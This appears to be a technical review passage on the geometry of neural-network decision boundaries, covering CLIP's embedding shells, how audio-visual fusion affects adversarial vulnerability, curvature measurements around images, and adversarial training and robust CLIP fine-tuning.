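In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that before CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, the image vectors form a thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell and the caption vectors form another. For images from COCO, the distance from the shell's centre was nearly always close to 7.6. Each shell's centre is about as far from the origin as it is from the shell. Two of the 512 coordinates were enough to separate all images from all captions.

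Because the shells are off-centre, a vector close in direction to the average is relatively similar to all the others. Common scenes tend to lie near this direction and unusual ones farther away. Levi and Gilboa argue that this helps training, because a common scene may fit several captions in a batch, although the loss counts all but one of them as wrong. A common image can also have an unusual caption, and two separate shells let the model place each appropriately.

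On this view, the gap has a function. When Levi and Gilboa shifted the image shell towards or away from the origin, the loss was lowest near the shell's trained position. The distributions of average similarity for images and captions also matched best there. These results show that the gap helps keep the loss low, but not that the need to match the distributions created it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, describe a finer structure of clusters on a sphere. They first remove the ellipsoidal stretch by rescaling each modality's embeddings to vary equally in all directions, then scale each vector to length 1. They model the result as a sum of clusters, each with a density at vector u proportional to exp(κμ·u), where μ is the cluster's centre and κ its tightness. Each cluster corresponds to a group of related concepts. On COCO, the model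 cut a standard error measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 67.76% to 48.00%.

The boundary between two captions is flat under either description, but the distribution of the embeddings affects how many images lie close to it. A boundary that runs between two clusters can leave most images at some distance, while a boundary between captions for two similar dog breeds may cut through the middle of one cluster.

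## How combining audio, video or text bends the boundary

CLIP compares an image with a text only at the last step, and the boundary between two captions is flat in its embedding space. Fusion models combine the modalities earlier and compute their scores from the result. How they combine the vectors determines whether the fusion step itself bends the boundary.

### Adding, concatenating and multiplying

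Suppose an audio encoder reduces a clip's soundtrack to one number, a, and a video encoder reduces its frames to another, v. The model answers "yes" if the product a·v exceeds 1. The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are both "yes", since each has a product of 4, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is "no". The "yes" region is therefore not convex. It has two separate pieces, each of them convex, like the region x₁x₂ > 1 in the discussion of attention.

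An attacker who starts at (2, 2) and lowers one number by 1.2 gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the answer is still "yes". Lowering both by 1.2 gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which changes the answer to "no".

Now suppose the model adds the numbers and answers "yes" if a + v exceeds 2. The boundary is a straight line, yet the attack still works. Lowering one number by 1.2 leaves a sum of 2.8, so the answer is still "yes", while lowering both leaves 1.6, which changes it to "no". So a joint attack succeeding where attacks on one modality fail doesn't show that fusion has bent the boundary.

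Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call an image-text model additive if its score is the sum of one function of the text and one function of the image. A model that concatenates two embeddings, a and v, and applies a linear layer is additive, because the layer computes w₁a + w₂v + b. Only the encoders can bend an additive model's boundary in the space of raw inputs.

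Non-linear layers after the concatenation can make the effect of one modality depend on the other. Four ReLUs can compute |a + v| − |a − v|, which is twice the smaller of |a| and |v|, negated if a and v have opposite signs. If the model outputs "yes" when this value exceeds 2, the "yes" region again has two pieces, each with a square corner instead of a curved edge.

Attention can multiply one modality by another. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* describes a model that locates the source of a sound in a video frame, using the audio vector as the query and the visual vectors at different positions as the keys. If there are two positions, with dot products a·v and 0, the first gets more than about 73% of the weight exactly when a·v exceeds 1.

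The table compares these rules with one that answers "yes" if either number exceeds 1. The last two columns give the decrease from (2, 2) needed to reach the boundary.

| Rule for "yes" | Shape of the "yes" region | Decrease in one modality only | Decrease in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + v exceeds 2 | convex | 2 | 1 each |
| a·v exceeds 1 | two pieces | 1.5 | 1 each |
| both above 1, or both below −1 | two pieces | 1 | 1 each |
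| a or v exceeds 1 | one piece, non-convex | impossible | 1 each |

All four rules are equally vulnerable to a joint attack. Two of the non-convex rules are easier to attack through one modality than adding is, and the third cannot be attacked that way. Vulnerability to a single-modality attack depends on whether the rule needs both modalities to agree or accepts either one.

### Whether trained models use these interactions

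*MultiViz* (2022), a set of tools for inspecting multimodal models, detects interactions through the mixed second derivative of the score, which measures how the effect of one input changes as the other varies. This derivative is 1 for a·v and 0 for any additive model. The test can miss interactions in ReLU networks, because the mixed derivative of |a + v| − |a − v| is zero wherever it exists. Comparing the scores of four input pairs avoids this problem. The quantity f(2, 2) − f(2, −2) − f(−2, 2) + f(−2, −2) is 16 for this function and 0 for any additive one.

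Hessel and Lee's method also compares whole inputs. It runs the model on every pairing of a text and an image from the test set, including mismatched ones. For each real pair, it adds the text's average score to the image's average score and subtracts the overall average. The result is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores. They tested the method on an artificial task, similar to the worked example, where the label was the sign of a dot product between two random vectors. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy, while its additive approximation reached 53.8%, close to guessing.

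An additive approximation of a transformer, which removes the interactions between image and text, lowered its accuracy on VQA 2.0 from 70.3% to 40.5%. VQA 2.0 is a set of questions about images, balanced by its makers so that models need both modalities. But on seven tasks with image-text posts from social media, removing the interactions often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even where a transformer had beaten a linear model. A model with attention layers may therefore behave almost additively on ordinary data. Its boundary could still differ from the additive one at inputs outside the test set, including adversarial examples.

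### The 2022 audio-visual study

The claim that multimodal boundaries are highly non-convex comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2022 studied models that recognise events in video clips. Their audio encoder combined convolutions with self-attention, and their video encoder combined convolutions over space and time with a transformer. The main model concatenated the audio and video features midway through the network. They trained it on AudioSet, which has about two million ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 527 types of sound, and on Kinetics-Sounds, which has about 22,000 training clips in 34 classes.

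They attacked the models with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the budget, here 0.1 in the ℓ₂ norm. The table gives accuracy for Kinetics-Sounds and mean average precision for AudioSet. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks clips that contain each sound above clips that don't, and a perfect score is 1.

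| Model | Attack | AudioSet | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video | none | 0.427 | 86.5% |
| Audio and video | audio only | 0.310 | 85.6% |
| Audio and video | video only | 0.339 | 6.6% |
| Audio and video | both | 0.182 | 5.0% |
| With mix-up | none | 0.424 | 85.5% |
| With mix-up | both | 0.234 | 15.2% |
| With adversarial training | none | 0.397 | not reported |
| With adversarial training | both | 0.199 | not reported |
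| Audio alone | none | 0.383 | not reported |
| Audio alone | audio | 0.183 | not reported |

On AudioSet, the joint attack lowered performance by 0.245, more than the separate attacks combined (0.117 and 0.088). An additive model, such as the rule a + v > 2, can also produce a joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops, so this result does not by itself show that the modalities interact.

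Li and colleagues also proved that an attack on one modality can fool a fused model even if it is too small to fool that modality's own classifier. Suppose the correct answer requires a negative total, and audio contributes −2 and video +1. Raising the audio score to −0.5 makes the total positive, although audio alone would still give the correct answer. The proof applies to inputs on which the modalities disagree and assumes a linear layer over concatenated features. The weakness it identifies therefore comes from adding the modalities' scores, which does not bend the boundary any further. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that fusion makes such attacks possible by further distorting an already non-convex boundary.

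The attack was fairly modest. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used a budget of 0.3 on spectrograms of 400 × 64 values. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a spectrogram of that size, changes each value by about 0.0006. The 2022 paper calls its perturbations universal, which normally means one change for all clips, but its formula defines a separate change for each clip. If the attack was universal, it was weaker than one tailored to each clip, and the figures under attack may overstate how robust the models are.

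### What the convexity and density scores measure

To link these results to the boundary's shape, Li and colleagues gave each class a convexity score. They picked 2,000 random points on the segments between feature vectors of the same class and computed the share that the model still assigned to that class. AudioSet sound classes with higher scores tended to lose a smaller share of their performance under attack.

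In the product example, half of the segment from (2, 2) to (−2, −2) lies in the "yes" region. If the examples are split evenly between the two pieces, in mirror-image positions like these, half of all random pairs cross the gap and the score is 0.75. If only 1% of the examples are in the second piece, about 2% of pairs cross the gap and the score is 0.99, although the region is still in two pieces. The test would miss a dent containing one in 2,000 of the possible sample points about 37% of the time, but an attacker might find it.

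The score can also be too low, because its endpoints are clips that the dataset labels as the class, and the model may misclassify some of them. Tětková and colleagues distinguish these data labels from the labels that a model assigns. With data labels, even a class with a perfectly flat boundary scores below 1 if the model gets some of its clips wrong, so the score partly measures accuracy.

Accuracy might also explain the correlation with robustness. Li and colleagues found that the model was more robust on simple sounds, such as sirens and bells, than on traffic noise. If the model recognises a sound easily, clips of that sound may lie far from the boundary, which would raise both the convexity score and the robustness without one causing the other. Li and colleagues also computed the convexity scores from each encoder's features before fusion, so the correlation is not evidence about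 any bends that fusion adds.

The density score measures how tightly a class fills the outer part of its feature space. It uses two balls centred on the average of the class's feature vectors. The larger, of radius R, reaches the farthest of the class's n clips, and the smaller, of radius R_τ, contains a share τ of them, such as 80%. The score is

ρ = (n − τn) / (log V(R) − log V(R_τ)),

where V is the volume of a ball. Li and colleagues expected a dense outer shell to protect the samples inside it, and they found that denser classes also tended to be more robust.

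The paper gives the volume of a d-dimensional ball in the ℓ_p norm as (2Γ(1/p + 1)R)² / Γ(d/p + 1), where Γ is the gamma function. The exponent should be d, not 2. Using 2 would change the denominator of ρ from d·log(R/R_τ) to 2·log(R/R_τ), making every score d/2 times too high. If the calculations used the printed formula, the ranking of the classes would stay the same, but more classes would pass the fixed density threshold in Li and colleagues' defence.

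A larger problem is that the density score grows with the size of the class. A class with ten times as many clips, spread in the same way, has ten times the score. The 2020 study found that classes with more training data, such as speech and music, were relatively robust, so the link between density and robustness may partly reflect the amount of data.

### Mix-up and adversarial training

Mix-up trains a model on blends of two clips, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Li and colleagues applied it to pairs from different classes with convexity scores below 0.5 and density scores above 8. On AudioSet, it outperformed adversarial training both with and without an attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, it tripled accuracy under the joint attack, but only to 15.2%. Mean average precision also rose, from 0.513 to 0.734, but the probability that the model ranks a clip with a given event above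 one without it fell from 0.824 to 0.623.

These gains do not establish that convexity caused them, because the blends lie between different classes, whereas the convexity score concerns points between members of the same class. Li and colleagues outlined three classes in a t-SNE plot as evidence that mix-up made regions more convex. This technique arranges high-dimensional points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close, but it does not preserve straight lines, so a class's outline in the plot can differ greatly from its outline in the original space. Tětková and colleagues found that a t-SNE plot of a pretrained model's last layer did not clearly show convex regions, although regions at that layer are always convex.

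Adversarial training did better in later comparisons. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, attacked Kinetics-Sounds models with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. Accuracy was 26.8% with ordinary training, 32.7% with mix-up and 50.7% with adversarial training. On UCF101, a set of action videos, accuracy was 43.1% with ordinary training, only 19.2% with mix-up and 59.8% with adversarial training.

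Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, designed a stronger joint attack. The attack raises the loss, makes the audio and visual features less similar to each other, and targets features that stay constant over time. Under this attack, defences based on adversarial training outperformed the others, including mix-up, by 10.9 percentage points on Kinetics-Sounds.

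### Joint and single-modality attacks

If each modality has its own budget, the best joint attack is never weaker than the best attack on one modality, because the attacker can leave the other unchanged. How much stronger it is depends on how strongly each modality influences the score. For additive fusion, Yang and colleagues describe this influence with a number η for each modality. It is the weight that the last layer gives to the modality's evidence, multiplied by the most that this evidence can change per unit of input. If the margin is L, the smallest successful attack has an ℓ₂ length of at least

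L / √(η₁² + η₂²)

for a joint attack, and at least L/η₁ for an attack on the first modality alone.

In the additive example at (2, 2), the margin is 2 and η₁ and η₂ are both 1. The formulas give a joint distance of 1.41 and a distance of 2 for each modality alone, all of which are exact. Because the joint distance is smaller than either separate one, certificates for each modality do not combine into a joint certificate. If η₁ were 10, the joint distance would be 0.199 and the distance for the first modality alone would be 0.200, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by also changing the second. This may be why attacking the audio as well as the video lowered accuracy only from 6.6% to 5.0% in the 2022 study's Kinetics-Sounds model. Yang and colleagues' assumptions do not hold for transformers in which both modalities influence every token.

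Studies differ on which modality is weaker, even on the same dataset. In Yang and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds model, attacking the audio lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 11.0%, while attacking the video with the same ℓ₂ budget lowered it only to 61.6%, the reverse of the 2022 result. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, attacks on either modality lowered accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 72.4% to below 7%. The weaker modality therefore depends on the model and the attack as well as the dataset. Equal budgets are also not directly comparable, because the modalities have no common unit.

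An attacker can exploit the difference in robustness between modalities by using more of the perturbation budget on the weaker one. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate each modality's weakness by multiplying the length of its feature vector by the length of the loss gradient with respect to that vector. Dividing the budget according to these estimates made their attacks stronger. They also trained models with a penalty on large gradients, which improved robustness by 11% to 22% on three datasets.

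With multiplicative fusion, the weaker modality can change from one input to the next. At (a, v) = (4, 1), an attacker reaches the boundary a·v = 1 by lowering v by 0.75 or a by 3. At (1, 4), lowering a by 0.75 or v by 3 is enough. An attacker therefore has to estimate which modality is weaker for each input.

### Whether more modalities help

A second modality helps if the attacker cannot change it. In the 2022 study, when the attacker changed only the audio, the fused model scored 0.310 on AudioSet, compared with 0.183 for the audio-only model. When the attacker changed both modalities, the fused model scored 0.182, about the same as the audio-only model. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* had reported mixed results a year earlier. Under a joint attack, the fused model's accuracy on a set of music videos was 15.4%, compared with 11.5% for a video-only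 model under attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, the fused model did worse, with 8.1% compared with 18.7% for the video-only model.

Even two clean modalities may not protect a model from an attack on a third. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested models that recognise kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound. Attacking any one of the three lowered the accuracy for complete actions from about 30% to 0%, whether the model concatenated the features or averaged the scores of three separate classifiers. Averaging is additive, so extra bends from fusion cannot explain its failure. It fails because nothing limits the attacked modality's score. If two clean classifiers each score the correct answer 2 points above a wrong one, and the attacked classifier scores it 10 points below, the wrong answer has the higher average.

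Their defence makes fusion less additive. A small network compares the features, estimates which modality is inconsistent with the others, and gives more weight to a combination that leaves it out. On a driving dataset, average precision for detecting cars under an attack on the camera images rose from 14.3% to 85.1%, even though the attack was designed to counter the defence. The three inputs there were highly redundant, since each was enough to detect most cars. In the kitchen videos, where the modalities overlapped less, accuracy for actions under attack recovered to only 17–22%. Each attack altered a single modality, so the results do not show how well the defence would work if an attacker made several modalities support the same wrong answer.

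Comparisons of fusion methods also show that interactions alone do not explain vulnerability. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, accuracy on the music videos under a joint attack was 15.4% with concatenation and 3.8% with summed features, a difference of 12 videos in a test set of 104. Both models are additive because their last layer is linear, although the paper suggests that more interaction between audio and video weakens robustness. The models differ in that summing forces the model to use the same weights for audio and video features.

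Combining the modalities late seems to help when only one is under attack. In the 2020 AudioSet study, Li and colleagues attacked the audio of models that fused the modalities at different stages. Mean average precision fell from 0.41 to 0.07 with early fusion and from 0.44 to 0.27 with late fusion. The late-fusion model was also larger, which may account for part of the difference. Yang, Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they treated several frames of a video as separate inputs and attacked one of them. As the number of frames rose from two to five, accuracy under attack rose from 46.9% to 67.0% with late fusion, but only from 16.3% to 22.5% with early fusion. They suggest that late fusion keeps the attacked input from interfering with the processing of the clean ones.

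Making one modality robust does not necessarily protect the whole model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a finding that adversarial training on one input channel can reduce robustness to attacks on the others. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an encoder with adversarial training on images alone had an average captioning score of 7.26 under a strong attack, compared with 13.03 for FARE, a robust version of CLIP's image encoder. The paper concludes that large-scale adversarial training on multimodal data is the critical factor.

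## What measurements of trained boundaries show

Adversarial training makes models harder to attack, and one proposed reason is that it flattens their decision boundaries. Testing this requires measuring trained networks, because theory shows only which shapes a boundary can take. Nearly all such measurements come from image classifiers, most of them small.

### How to measure curvature in thousands of dimensions

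A measurement usually starts at z, the boundary point nearest to an image x. An attack that minimises the size of its change to x can find z approximately. The line from x to z meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise some other boundary point would be closer. Paiton and colleagues then look for the nearest boundary point in a direction perpendicular to that line, then in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on. Each search adds one axis to a subspace centred on the image.

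To describe the bending at z, let F be the score of the image's own class minus the rival's score, so that F is positive inside the image's region and zero on the boundary. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

where ∇F is the gradient of F at z and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The matrix −H/‖∇F‖, restricted to directions along the boundary, is called the shape operator. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the directions in which they occur. An image with 3,072 numbers has 3,071 of them.

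The boundary wraps around the image in directions of positive curvature and bends away from it in directions of negative curvature. For example, suppose an image is at the origin of a three-dimensional space, and its class region is F > 0, where F = 1 − x₃ − 0.2x₁² + 0.1x₂². The nearest boundary point is (0, 0, 1), where the principal curvatures are 0.4 along x₁ and −0.2 along x₂. The negative curvature makes the region non-convex there: it contains (0, 2, 1.2) and (0, −2, 1.2) but not their midpoint, (0, 0, 1.2). The average curvature is still positive, so a positive average does not establish convexity.

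At the boundary point nearest an image, positive curvature cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the distance from the image to that point. The ball of radius r around the image lies inside the decision region, so a boundary that curved around the image more tightly than the ball would cut into it. When r = 0.1, positive curvature can be at most 10, while negative curvature has no limit.

Paiton and colleagues report that earlier formulas, including the one Poole and colleagues used, give wrong curvatures for a sphere. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, they list an average error of 1/(nr) for Poole's formula. One extra zero among n values would produce exactly this error, and the formula includes the direction across the boundary. Its other values appear to be correct. A formula from a 2019 thesis projects onto the boundary without first scaling the gradient to length 1. Its errors are much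 larger than those of Poole's formula for spheres of radius 1 and 10, but smaller for radius 0.1.

In ReLU networks, the second derivatives are zero inside every linear piece. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function, while other studies compare the gradients at two points close together.

### Whether each class forms one region

Fawzi and colleagues searched for paths between inputs that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, assigned to the same class. The search tries the straight segment first. If the segment leaves the region, the search moves its midpoint to the nearest point it can find inside the region, then repeats the procedure on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

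- two photographs
- a photograph and an adversarial image made from a photograph of another class
- a photograph and an image of random noise, altered to get the same answer

The search found a roughly straight path for all 1,000 pairs, so the share of unconnected pairs of that kind is probably below 0.3%. A class could still have many isolated pockets that such samples rarely hit. Fawzi and colleagues also checked the paths only at sampled points, so they could have missed a thin strip of another class.

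This result and Fort's estimate of about 10³⁰⁰ cells around an image could both hold, even if Fort's assumptions were correct. Fort's cells are areas of high confidence, and many of them can belong to one decision region. In a 1,000-class network, a class can be the top prediction with a probability barely above 0.1%. Two cells where "cat" has a probability above 0.9 can therefore be separate peaks, joined by inputs that the network still classifies as "cat", but with less confidence. Cells may also join outside the range of Fort's perturbations, as the fingers of a hand look separate in a slice that misses the palm.

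### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. On average, the large majority were close to zero. The rest were positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, so the region of another class typically bulges towards the image.

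The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the average curvature. The text and the detection algorithm treat it as negative near photographs, but a table lists it as positive for 97% of photographs on one network and 94% on the other. The printed formula also omits the same scaling as the thesis. Paiton and colleagues later found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to have a negative average curvature near photographs, which supports the negative sign.

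As with the large sphere described earlier, even a slight average curvature can affect random noise but not an attack. Here the average curvature is negative, so noise crosses the boundary less often than it would cross a flat one, but the nearest boundary point is at the same distance.

The strongly curved directions were similar for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images was also unusually curved along the leading ones. These 200 directions make up 6.5% of the dimensions. In one network, the part of an adversarial perturbation along them had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two photographs. A path between two photographs therefore runs mostly along directions in which the boundary is flat, which helps explain why the path usually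 stays in the region.

Noise confined to the 200 directions also changed more answers than noise at right angles to them, but this does not show that curvature causes the vulnerability. An image's shortest adversarial perturbation crosses the boundary at a right angle, while the directions in which the boundary curves at that point run along it. The overlap must therefore come from directions in which the boundary curves near some images and that point straight at the boundary near others. The network may respond strongly to changes in these directions, which could produce both the curvature and the vulnerability.

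*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) showed that the boundary has positive curvature along some of the directions shared across images. In these directions it curves around many images, even though its average curvature over all directions may be negative.

Fawzi and colleagues also used the sign of the average curvature to detect attacks. An adversarial image just across the boundary is on the other side of the same bend, so the sign is reversed. With a suitable threshold, the test was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet, a larger ImageNet network, but it became less accurate with larger perturbations. A related calculation recovered the original label of 92% of attacked images on GoogLeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

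### Fifty directions around a photograph

Paiton and colleagues studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and found 50 directions for each image. They used ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, with and without adversarial training. For ResNet-50, the table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given ℓ₂ distance along the first and tenth directions, calculated from the accuracies they report.

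| ℓ₂ distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, every image had a boundary within the standard budget of 0.5, even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundaries several times farther away.

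These distances also suggest that the boundaries bend. If the boundaries with the nine other classes were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions, because a direction parallel to all nine boundaries never reaches any of them. The search found 50, but this doesn't prove that the boundaries bend, because the search was approximate. A direction that slightly misses the shortest route leaves part of that route for later searches to find.

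Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in each subspace to examine the regions between the axes. As they added dimensions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas, which contradicts the early idea that they lie in isolated pockets.

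Slow growth alone is weaker evidence, because the typical distance to a flat boundary also grows slowly, as the square root of the number of dimensions. The averages also leave out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. They covered as little as 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Since the omitted boundaries tend to be more distant, the averages probably understate the typical distance.

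The curvature measurements used 50 of the images and ten directions per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the regions were locally non-convex at all of them. The boundary was more strongly curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and more curved between a photograph and its adversarial version than between two photographs. A random two-dimensional slice can therefore make a boundary look flatter than it is in the directions an attacker would use.

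Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the photographs. The difference was larger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy did.

Adversarial training also tended to increase the variety of classes near an image. In ResNet-50, it raised the entropy of the classes around deer images from 1.41 to 1.98, where 2.20 would mean an equal share for each of the other nine classes. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but only six in WideResNet.

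The results on MNIST digits were broadly similar, though the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. Many pixels in these images are already fully black or white, which leaves less room to change them.

### The area of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues estimate how much boundary a region of the input space contains, rather than its curvature at single points. They call this amount the boundary's volume, although for a surface it corresponds to area. To estimate it, they sample 100,000 random points and count how many get a different answer after an attack that takes one fast gradient sign step of size ε. A thin layer extending a distance ε on both sides of a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so the share of points that change answer is proportional to the area if the attack is reliable. If the attack misses some nearby boundaries, the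 share is too low.

They sampled three regions: the whole input space, small cubes around training images, and the neighborhoods of points where a straight line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary. They trained ten networks at each level of dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, and compared the area with test accuracy. They left the whole input space out of this comparison because the measurements there were noisy.

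In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the area near training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the highest accuracy. The area around the crossing points generally increased with dropout.

The results for fully connected networks were inconsistent. On MNIST, the area around the crossing points fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another. On Fashion MNIST, the highest accuracy coincided with a maximum of that area, while on CIFAR-10 three peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima. Burfitt and colleagues say that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point of one of the two areas. Such a match could easily arise by chance, because there are two areas and either a minimum or a maximum counts.

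In most experiments, training time also increased with the dropout rate, so dropout was not the only thing that varied. The experiments did not compare area with adversarial robustness. A large area also need not mean strong bending, since the folding network's boundary consists of parallel flat sheets.

### Whether flattening causes robustness

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways, so the flatter boundary might be a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by flattening a network without adversarial training. They reduced the curvature of the training loss, which is easier to compute than the curvature of the boundary.

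They first approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the answer, g the gradient of the loss, and ν its largest curvature. The smallest successful change then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, this bound is 1 for a flat loss, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. They also derived an upper bound, which is close to the lower one when the gradient points in the most curved direction. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43. At that similarity, with ν = 4, the smallest successful change would be between 0.5 and 0.61.

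The training method adds a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a small step:

(1/h²) · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, h is the length of the step and z is a direction in which the curvature tends to be high. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
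|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty gave the networks most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, which is the best evidence that flattening the loss is a cause of robustness. Adversarial training still did better on both networks, by 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points, so it may do more than flatten the loss, or may flatten it more effectively.

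The experiment does not isolate the effect of the boundary's shape, because a flatter loss need not mean a flatter boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary but a curved loss, and halving all its scores reduces the loss's curvature at the boundary to a quarter without moving the boundary. The penalty may also have directly changed the slope of the scores or the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary is also not enough for robustness, as tilted flat boundaries show.

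Other work limits curvature through the network's design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent the common fall in robustness on new images as adversarial training continues. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a network's curvature that training can penalise. If no layer can increase distances, this bound is the sum of the layers' bounds.

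### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images can make it more robust. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) compared GRACE, their own method, with several earlier ones. TeCoA pulls the vectors of attacked images toward those of their class captions, while FARE keeps them close to the original model's image vectors. PMG-AFT also keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and attacked with a budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The last two columns are averages over eight other datasets.

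| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.4% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 38.8% | 20.8% |
| FARE | 47.4% | 13.9% | 44.7% | 19.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 45.2% | 22.0% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 59.6% | 21.1% |

GRACE's main advantage is its accuracy on clean images. Under attack, PMG-AFT did slightly better in both comparisons. On Chopra and colleagues' summary score for adversarial accuracy, GRACE gets 22.4 and PMG-AFT 19.6, but a quarter of that score is accuracy on unaltered photographs that are naturally hard to classify. That is why the original CLIP scores 8.8 even though the attack reduces its accuracy to almost zero on every dataset.

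GRACE flattens the loss with respect to the model's weights, not the image's pixels. During training, it searches for small changes to the weights and the image that together raise the loss, and trains the model to withstand both. A separate term keeps an image's vector similar when the image is attacked or the weights change. GRACE's largest curvature in weight space was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, but TeCoA's was nearly as low without an explicit term for flattening.

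GRACE attacks images and weights together, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of flattening. Adding the joint attack to ordinary fine-tuning raised the summary score from 8.2 to 17.2. Giving the most sharply curved layers more complex weight changes raised it to 22.2, which suggests that targeting curvature helps. However, a version of TeCoA that, like GRACE, trained only small added matrices reached 22.5 without explicit flattening. That version's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 60.0%, compared with 74.2% for GRACE, so GRACE's extra terms may mainly preserve clean accuracy. None of these results shows whether CLIP's boundary in pixel space became flatter.

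### How little is known about multimodal models

No one appears to have published measurements of the curvature, connectedness or area of a vision-language model's boundary in pixel space. Attacks on CLIP give only an upper limit on the distance from an image to the boundary. They reduce accuracy to nearly zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, so almost every correctly classified image has a boundary within that distance. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is an ℓ₂ distance of at most 6.1. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of CLIP's high-confidence sets in pixel space, but not the shape of the boundary.

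Most other geometric work on these models studies the embedding space, where the boundary between two captions is known exactly. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) models a gradual change in an image's meaning as a circular path through that space, parameterized by an angle φ. The difference between two captions' scores then has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so a formula gives the points where the answer changes. Unless the two captions tie along the whole path, a full circle crosses their boundary at most twice. The formula does not show how far the pixels must change to move the image's embedding along the path.

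In *AGC*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) also measured directions in CLIP's embedding space. They altered attacked images in various ways, such as by randomly changing the perspective, and calculated whether moving towards the altered image's vector would raise the correct caption's lead. The alterations that raised the lead most also restored the most correct answers.

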